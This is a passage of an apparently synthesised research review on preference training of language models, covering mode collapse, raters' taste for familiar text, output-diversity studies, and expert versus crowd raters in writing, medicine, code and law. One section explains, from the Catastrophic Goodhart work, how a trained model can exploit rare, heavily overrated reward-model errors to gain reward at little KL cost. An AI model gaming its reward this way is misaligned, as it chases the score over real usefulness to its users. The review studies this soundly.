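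Xiao and colleagues also looked for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The starting model usually made one answer vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They take this as evidence that collapse happens in practice, but they also suspect that the starting model's extreme odds come from differences in length. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a short one with the same content. The test therefore shows extreme odds between exact wordings. An opinion or style can be worded in many ways, so it could survive even if nearly all of those wordings became rare.

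Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the optimum matches the raters' percentages. On OPT-1.3B this produced near-gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model had never learned to reject them. A repaired version applies the new term only to answers whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold. It reduced a measure of mismatch between model and raters by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The KL penalty still applies below the threshold, so the new term does not help the rarest answers. Even a model that matched the raters perfectly would give only 27% of its replies in the expert style, regardless of who was asking.

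### Raters' taste for familiar text

Unusual answers can also lose reward simply for being unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y)

plus noise, where r_true is how useful the answer really is. The logarithm of an answer's probability under a model without preference training stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to it.

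*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings to see whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47.

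Substituting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/λ) × e^(r_true(y)/λ)

The exponent on π₀ is now greater than 1, so the trained model exaggerates the starting model's tendencies even among answers of equal value. If α/λ is 1, a style with a 10% share drops to 1.2%, because its odds go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 81, although nobody thinks it is worse. Typicality decides between equally good answers, which are common when a request has many good answers.

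The estimate of α doesn't give the size of this effect in a real model. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or relevance, and if the more typical one tends to be clearer, some of the apparent bias is good judgement. The bias may not be purely human. Across four preference datasets, models without preference training gave the winning answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, and GPT-4 judged the answers in one of those datasets.

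Most raters may prefer a standard explanation to specialist shorthand with equally good content, because the shorthand is less familiar to them. A bias towards familiar phrasing would also favour the stock AI prose that expert readers dislike.

### How much variety current models have lost

The best-known measurement is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models each answer a sample of 100 requests, 50 times per request. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

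When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

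In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these numbers look worse than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. In a variant of the original test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The repetition is real, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

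Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. The river metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, so a group of people might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They confirmed the repetition in a different set of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805. A river appeared in 80.5% of these models' metaphors about time.

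The Hivemind results also don't show that preference training makes models resemble each other, since they come from finished models. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, and mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible explanations. They have more direct evidence about preferences, from having 25 people judge each item. Reward models tracked these human ratings less well on answers of similar overall quality that individual raters disagreed about.

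To find out which stages of training reduce variety, researchers need saved copies of a model from each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used Olmo 3, an open model that comes with such copies. The study generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering, "Instruct" models answer directly, and both start from the same base model. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety.

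| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in direct preference optimisation | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

In the Think version, nearly all the loss came before preference training. Its fine-tuning examples came from just two other models, which narrowed it so much that preference training had little left to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider mix of sources, and preference training accounts for about a third of its loss. The final reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check, so it isn't evidence about raters' tastes. Some of the Instruct version's preference pairs also came from GPT judges, so even the 23 points don't isolate the effect of human raters.

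Evidence from other models is also mixed. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that a variety score for Tülu 3 fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training, but that drop includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Preference training often narrows a model's answers, sometimes by a lot, but counting the answers missing from a finished product doesn't show how many of them raters rejected.

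### What the narrowing removes

Some of the lost answers were wrong. To separate these from lost correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, on tasks where a program can check answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from dropping mistakes, which is an improvement for most users of a programming assistant. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, 83% remained.

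Creative writing has no correct answers to separate from incorrect ones. The base model's 16 stories per prompt contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct ones, and the finished models' stories about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This benefits a reader who wants one good story but may hurt a reader with unusual taste, and an average win rate would hardly show that loss. Variety fell by 78% in the Think version on prompts from PRISM, which test whether a model imposes a single view on contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared.

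Selecting answers by agreement can also reduce accuracy when the common answer is false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

### Variety that returns on request

Training can make an answer rare without removing the model's ability to write it. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. A plain request for one joke tends to return the same typical joke each time, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied list. For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. On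 Tülu 3 after preference training, it raised the variety score from 5.3% to about 15%, still below the base model's 22.5%.

Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come simply from asking for several answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The gap between the two kinds of list was wider for poems, which averaged 2.07 for a plain list and 2.39 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers. The method also takes more computation, since the model has to write several answers, and less capable models sometimes write worse ones.

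Schaeffer and colleagues tested simpler changes of wording, such as telling the model that it is a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The models used the less common ideas more often, with little sign of new ones.

These results weaken the claim that preference training destroys minority answers. But someone who has never seen a good expert-style answer may not know that a different answer exists, and so may have no reason to ask for five alternatives.

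### Answers that nobody gets to compare

Narrowing also affects the next round of data collection, because raters usually compare answers that a model has written. If a style makes up 10% of the model's answers, 18% of random pairs will compare it with the common style. If its share is 3.9%, about 7.5% of pairs will. If its share is 0.0005%, only one pair in 100,000 will, or about ten in a million. If raters still preferred the style 27% of the time, they would choose it in about three of those ten.

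When a rare answer appears in few or no comparisons, a developer can't tell whether nobody wants it or raters just haven't seen it. The reward model will still score the answer, but that score depends on how raters judged other answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses no preferences, but it helps determine which answers raters see.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, examines standard preference collection within the whole learning pipeline. Its experiments illustrate that existing practices cannot learn certain preferences, which is why the dataset uses a different method to sample candidate answers. The paper aims to make diverse preferences visible in the data so that developers can decide what to do about them. It does not argue that an assistant should act on every preference it can learn.

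Deliberately varying the candidate answers lets developers study rare styles with fewer comparisons. In the example, a developer who always offered one answer in each style would learn from every comparison instead of one in 100,000. But this creates the mismatch between compared answers and the starting model's output that Oko and colleagues showed worsens RLHF's worst case. Raters will also reject an example of a rare style if it is clumsily written. And if developers still pool all the choices, the majority can outvote a minority preference even when there is better evidence of it.

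### Rare prompts

A rare prompt causes a different problem, because raters may have judged few or no answers to anything like it. This is especially likely if they skip subjects they don't know, as InstructGPT's raters generally did. The reward model then has to extrapolate from more common prompts. If raters usually liked long answers with headings, the reward model may favour them even for a question about drug doses for dialysis patients, where a specialist might want one number and a warning.

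The optimisation formula doesn't adjust for missing evidence, so an error in a reward has the same effect whether the reward rests on ten thousand similar comparisons or on none. An error of 0.5 in the gap between two rewards multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(0.5/λ), which is 1.6 at λ = 1 and about 150 at λ = 0.1. Distributional preference learning wouldn't reveal the problem, since its spreads don't reflect a shortage of data.

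Extrapolation sometimes works, as InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French showed, and raters' dislike of rambling probably carries over to answers about nephrology. The studies of variety above don't sort prompts by their rarity in preference data, so they can't show how often extrapolation fails.

### Extreme reward errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail to contain a reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. The reward is U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of large errors falls off more slowly than any exponential curve.

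Suppose the starting model's chance of writing an answer overrated by more than t points is 1/t². Answers overrated by more than 1,000 points then turn up once in a million replies. If the assistant learns to give such answers once in a thousand replies, its average reward rises by at least 1 point, while the KL divergence rises by only about 0.006. Giving answers overrated by more than a million points once in a million replies also raises the average reward by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00001. By using ever more overrated answers, the assistant can gain any amount of reward for almost no penalty. The true value of its answers hardly changes, because it has learned only to exploit rare errors. Kwa and colleagues name this after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

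If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million answer is overrated by only about 5 points. Giving it once in a thousand replies would add about 0.005 to the reward for the same KL of 0.006, which is less than the penalty at λ = 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty raises the true value of the answers without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound.

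They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on text written by a chat model, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences to which the larger model would wrongly give very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 to the KL divergence, so the KL penalty would have outweighed the gain even at InstructGPT's λ of 0.02.

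The tests are reassuring about these two models, but they measured scores, not errors, and no search can cover every possible text. They also didn't use questions from real users, let alone from specialists, where the errors might be larger. Kwa and colleagues think the independence condition probably fails in practice. They describe a case where errors are light-tailed but occur only on answers of middling value. The highest scores then go to overrated middling answers, so pushing for ever higher scores doesn't produce excellent answers. A reward model that makes its largest errors on unfamiliar subjects would also break the independence condition.

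Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward. Capping does not correct the score of an expert-style answer that is rated 1 point too low, because an error that small is well within any sensible cap.

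## Experts and crowd raters judging the same answers

Researchers can measure how much the choice of raters matters by having experts and crowd raters judge the same answers. Any difference in their ratings must then come from the people, their instructions or chance. The experts in these studies are acting as raters, so the results do not directly show what experts want when they use an assistant.

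### Two groups of raters and the same 10,461 pairs

MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowd raters and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, and the dataset keeps every rater's choice. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used it to compare the two groups.

With only two raters in a group, the group's verdict is often a draw. Depending on the rule for breaking draws, experts and crowd raters favour opposite answers on anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. Jha therefore relied on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. On these pairs, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The 2.5% figure describes the same reversals, about 265 pairs, as a share of the whole dataset.

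Chance alone could produce a figure like 9.2%, which Jha regards as a floor because raters are more likely to agree on easy pairs. Suppose experts and crowd raters had identical preferences, and each person picked the less popular answer 18% of the time. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowd raters agreed with each other, the experts would still contradict the crowd raters about 9% of the time. Jha does not report how often reversals occur when raters are shuffled between the groups, which would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise.

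Results from MT-Bench, a set of test questions, also suggest caution. Its authors and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same pairs of answers, and they picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases. Neither group consisted of crowd raters, yet they contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd raters did.

Jha also had three AI judges, two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, compare a sample of 2,500 pairs. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, it matched the crowd's verdict 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the experts'. If the groups differed only by chance and were equally noisy, a judge should match both equally often, so this is some evidence of a real difference. In the analysis Jha had committed to in advance, which used all the pairs, the gap was only 2 to 4 points, and the margin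 of error included zero for two of the judges.

A developer who replaces crowd raters with an AI judge may therefore keep some of the crowd's preferences. Jha suggests that the judges could have picked these up from crowd-labelled training data, but could not test this. The lean was smallest in the judges least affected by the order of the answers.

Whether an AI judge agrees more with experts or with crowd raters seems to depend on the task and the judge. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges rated summaries and agreed with experts much more than with crowd raters on coherence, consistency and relevance. On consistency, one judge's agreement with the experts was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, worse than chance. On fluency, however, the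 crowd and both judges disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict.

### Why a stable ranking does not settle the matter

Switching from expert to crowd labels did not change the order of MultiPref's six models. Each model's score is an average over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in its favour mostly cancel reversals against it. The result also involved some luck, because two neighbouring models were only 0.8 percentage points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. If the models' scores are evenly spread over the same range, the estimated chance that a change of raters would change the order is 28% for six models, 86% for ten and more than 99.9% for twenty.

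A reward model is harder to get right than a ranking, because it has to learn from individual comparisons which features of an answer predict a win. The effect of reversed choices therefore depends on which comparisons they occur in. Suppose switching raters reverses 9.2% of choices at random. An answer that used to win 80% of its comparisons would then win about 74%, and its reward advantage would shrink from 1.39 points to 1.07, but it would still be preferred. If the same number of reversals were all in one tenth of the comparisons, such as those decided by technical detail, nearly all the choices in that tenth would flip. The reward model could then learn the opposite preference for technical detail, while the average over all comparisons would hardly change.

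Nobody has shown which of these cases better describes MultiPref. Jha found that verdicts differed about equally often whether the two models compared were close in quality or far apart, but did not break the reversals down by subject or style. Jha lists reward-model training among the uses that could be harmed, but as a conjecture, because the study tested only AI judges.

### Trained writers and general readers

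Experts can spot factual errors that other raters miss, but fiction contains few facts to get wrong. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares judgements of prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all graduates or students of American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the 50.

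The writers then served as expert judges, alongside 131 college-educated lay judges. Both groups compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. Three experts and five lay judges voted on each pair. The table shows how often the majority of each group preferred the AI excerpt.

| Question and type of AI | Experts | Lay judges | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
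| Better writing, prompted AI | 17.3% | 56.0% | 38.7 |
| Better writing, fine-tuned AI | 62.2% | 68.9% | 6.7 |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | 28.0% | 47.3% | 19.3 |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 81.1% | 80.0% | −1.1 |

The experts preferred human prose to the prompted models' prose in 82.7% of pairs, but preferred the fine-tuned model's prose to human prose in 62.2%. The paper's abstract says that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but the detailed results do not support this for the prompted models. A majority of the lay judges chose the AI excerpt as better written in 84 of 150 pairs, which could easily be chance, and the human excerpt as closer in style in 79.

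*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reported the same writing task with a larger sample of 516 general readers, who did show a mild preference for the prompted models' writing. The odds ratio in its favour was 1.82, which works out at about 57% of individual choices. The readers had no clear preference on style.

The gap remaining between experts and general readers after fine-tuning was also larger in the larger sample. With 131 lay judges, it was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. With 516 readers, it was about 12 points and clearly significant. Both groups now favoured the fine-tuned AI's writing, which general readers chose 70% of the time and experts 58%.

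The judges also explained their choices, and lay judges tended to reward writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, in which they more often quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's voice or how an image supported the theme. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. This resembles typicality bias, a preference for familiar, easily read text, although some readers may simply dislike Wallace. In a later interview, one of the expert writers admitted to looking mainly for readability too.

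Much of the experts' objection was to particular habits of AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned model's. The more strongly the program flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it, while general readers did not penalise such text. The density of clichés and similar stylistic features accounted for about a sixth of this effect among experts.

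A reward model trained on the lay judges' choices between the original excerpts would have learned little preference for the human prose. But training on good books won the experts over without any expert ratings. Developers who want prose that experts like may therefore get further by changing the examples a model imitates than by changing who rates its answers.

The experiment may overstate how much experts in general prefer human prose. The experts judged excerpts by people with similar training, so they may have been responding partly to a style they shared with the writers. The models also date from 2024.

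### Medicine, emotional support and law

Medical studies show that raters with different levels of knowledge can make the same choice. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to 70 questions about medicines. They preferred the physician's answer in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of cases respectively, but found factually wrong information in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers. If a developer recorded only which answer each evaluator preferred, the three evaluators' data would be almost identical.

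Expertise probably matters more when the better answer is less obvious. In this study, one answer was nearly always clearly better, so spotting an extra error rarely changed the choice. When both answers are fluent and mostly right, missing a single error could change which one a rater picks, and more comparisons will be like this as models improve.

Experts and laypeople can also agree that AI improves answers. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 36 health workers in Lagos answered 15 common questions from women, with and without ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians rated the answers written with ChatGPT higher on every measure, including accuracy and safety. Eight women who were not clinicians judged a sample of 128 pairs and found the answers written with ChatGPT more caring, more trustworthy and easier to understand.

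Laypeople's trust is an unreliable sign of medical quality, however. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave five physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients had posted online. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and actionable the answers were. The lay ratings were uniformly favourable and only sometimes matched the physicians'. Because the groups rated different qualities, the study does not show which answers each would have chosen if asked the same question.

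Experts and other raters can differ widely when they judge emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd raters judged the same conversations. In 48% of the conversations that experts typically judged dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts ever split in this way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowd raters judged each conversation, since more raters make it more likely that at least one will differ. But the absence of such splits among experts suggests that they shared a standard that some crowd raters did not use.

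The experts' standard may not be the right one for the person seeking support. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* compared how young people and health professionals rated answers from ChatGPT and from professionals. The young people found ChatGPT's answers more relevant and useful, while the health professionals' ratings showed no significant difference. The young people may have missed clinical weaknesses, but they are the intended users and can better judge whether an answer felt relevant to them.

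In law, developers may want models to reflect the lay view, because courts often ask how a reasonable person would understand a situation and legal training can distort the answer. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an earlier experiment that put the same questions to laypeople and to legal professionals from elite law schools. Most of the language models it tested gave answers closer to the laypeople's than to the professionals'. The paper considers this result encouraging, because a model that mainly reflected the views of legal elites would be of little use for checking judges' assumptions about ordinary people.

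### How far experts agree with one another

Hiring experts gives a developer a clear target only if the experts want roughly the same thing. MultiPref assumes that raters within each group do not vary, and leaves the question for later work. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so the choice of expert would have changed the label on half the data. Some of these disagreements may be mild, as when one expert picks a winner and the other calls a tie.

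Programmers disagree even more when the question is only about style. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that were meant to be equally correct but differed in how heavily commented, modular, readable or computationally complex they were. Three experienced programmers from a pool of 73 rated each pair on a scale from 0 (strong preference for one solution) to 5 (strong preference for the other). Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average.

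Experts' ratings for commenting differed by 1.93 on average, compared with 1.94 if every expert had picked a number from 0 to 5 at random. One programmer's rating was therefore almost no guide to another's. The programmers had passed a test of whether they could tell the styles apart, so the disagreement does not mean they were careless. The researchers also built the pairs around matters of taste, which makes disagreement more likely than in ordinary work. An assistant that always wrote the average expert's preferred number of comments would still write too many or too few for many experts.

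How well experts agree also depends on what they are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support responses on several qualities. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.80 on how soothing a response was but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the person's view. The 0.40 figure is uncertain because it comes from only 60 responses.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn to imitate individual experts. Nine experts, three language researchers and six people from the IT industry, had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, predict each expert's exact scores. Without any information about the expert, it correctly predicted 34% of one person's scores and 2% of another's.

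They then altered the model separately for each expert using model editing, which makes small, targeted changes. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 39% with a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the criteria each expert claimed to use lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points. Accuracy stayed the same for one expert and rose by 2 points for the other.

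Lin and colleagues suggest that experts cannot put all their judgement into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalising. Developers who grade answers against written rubrics therefore risk missing much of what the rubric writers look for. But the result comes from one small model and one editing technique, and a more capable model might make better use of the same criteria.

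The experts were not fully consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores were compared, and the percentages would fit a sample of only eight, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from each expert's own judgement varying over time.

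### Errors, unclear requests and taste

Whether a developer should hire better-informed raters depends on why the current raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Not counting cases where raters had only slight preferences or all called a tie, raters disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the percentages below can add up to more than 100.

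| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request that people could read in more than one way | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth and assumed knowledge | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and other faults in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals, in four separate categories | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |

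Factual errors and other faults played a part in 14% to 24% of the disagreements. Expert raters should help most with these, but knowledge of the subject may not be enough when a request is unclear. In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other starts to act like one. A database engineer might guess better than a crowd rater which answer the user wanted, but only the user can be sure.

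Disagreements over length and layout were the most common, and because these are matters of taste, they would remain even with better-informed raters. Disagreements over technical depth are the most relevant to expert users. They arise when one answer assumes more background than the other, as with two explanations of Schrödinger's cat where only one mentions the Copenhagen interpretation. A tenth of the disagreements in each dataset involved technical depth, and in those cases a single pooled score will favour either the novice or the specialist.

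Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the raters, and three researchers who sorted the same pairs agreed only moderately well. The researchers could also overlook a specialist error as easily as a crowd rater could, so errors may be more common than the table suggests. They sorted disagreements among all the raters of a pair, so the table can't show what causes the reversals between experts and crowd raters in particular.

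The researchers also tested whether reward models reflect disagreement between raters. When raters split evenly, a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model should give each answer close to a 50% chance of winning. They trained such a model on every individual choice in MultiPref, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new pairs, it gave the answer it scored higher an average 66.3% chance of winning where raters disagreed and 66.9% where they agreed. Training on majority verdicts alone raised these averages to 79.8% and 78.6%. Optimising an assistant with these rewards would therefore push it towards one side of a dispute about as strongly as towards an answer that everyone preferred.

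Results on MultiPref qualify the case for distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a spread of scores. The method's first test used deliberately conflicting instructions. On MultiPref's real disagreements, it was barely better than guessing. Given one pair of answers that raters disagreed about and one that they agreed about, the version with means and standard deviations would identify the disputed pair about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted raters' choices correctly 53% of the time, against 66% for the standard model trained on majority verdicts. Zhang and colleagues built a version that also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer. It identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time and predicted choices as well as the standard model, but it is still far from a reliable way to find out where people's needs differ.

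### What specialist-labelled training data has changed

Developers have begun to collect preference data from specialists on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared answers to some 40,000 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in 13 languages other than English. Raters of the general portion, nearly half the data, had to meet lower requirements.

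The researchers removed much of the disagreement before training. They had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three ratings that agreed best. If even those three were far apart, they dropped the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that somebody had missed something important. Agreement after this filtering was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the figure is not evidence that specialists naturally agree. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement of 0.39 in HelpSteer2 when they kept every rating. The filter probably removes some mistakes, but it also removes ratings from specialists whose preferences are unusual among specialists.

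Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different portions of the data, each starting from Llama 3.3 70B. They tested these models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure whether a model can identify the better of two answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Number of comparisons | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, overall | JudgeBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
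| General portion only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 66.7% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset | 9,125 | 77.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 54.8% |

The data from science and mathematics specialists did about as well overall as the general data, with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. That is encouraging for developers who can afford only a few experts. But the two portions contain different prompts, so the specialists' expertise may not be the reason.

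The model trained only on the code specialists' choices did worse on JudgeBench's coding questions than the model trained on the general portion. The scores suggest that the test had only about 42 questions, in which case the difference would be two answers. Wang and colleagues think the tests measure something different from what the specialists were judging. The coding tests count only whether a program works, whereas the rating instructions also covered comments and coding style. Programmers may well want both working code and good style, so the low scores do not show that the data would make a worse assistant for them.

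Including specialists' choices in the training data did not remove the reward model's bias toward long answers. The model trained on the three English-language portions of the data picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was longer. The accuracy of a model trained only on the multilingual portion fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English-language model was also trained on general raters' choices, so the specialists may not have caused the bias.

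Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train assistants. On Arena Hard, an automated test of 500 difficult requests from live users, the starting model scored 62.4. Training with the English-language reward model raised the score to 87.0, compared with 80.7 for an older NVIDIA reward model. On WildBench, a broader set of real requests, the two trained assistants scored almost the same, at 60.0 and 58.9. Language models judge both tests, so the scores do not show whether a chemist or a software engineer would find the new assistant more useful.

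None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hiring specialists. The older datasets differ from HelpSteer3-Preference in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, and Wang and colleagues did not have crowd raters judge the same pairs as a control. A developer could run a cleaner test with MultiPref by training one reward model on its experts' choices and another on its crowd raters', then asking expert users to compare the resulting assistants. Jha's study did not train either model.

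Mokhova and colleagues released their programmers' ratings for use in training. Because each pair has three separate ratings, a developer could study differences between programmers instead of filtering them out. The researchers have so far used the data only to evaluate existing models. The version of GPT-5 they tested came closest to the programmers' overall spread of ratings, but its ratings of individual pairs were still 1.85 points from the programmers' average.

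## What the votes and ratings of live users show

Live users judge answers to their own questions, so their votes and thumbs-up clicks can reveal preferences that ratings of somebody else's prompts miss. But users also choose what to ask, and specialists ask different questions than other people do. When specialists' votes differ from other users' votes, the reason may be the questions or the specialists themselves.

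### General and expert prompts on Arena

Arena, the public site where visitors compare anonymous models, was called LMArena until January 2026. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* uses data from 1 December 2025 to compare the scores of 139 models on general prompts and on "expert" prompts. The scores follow the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

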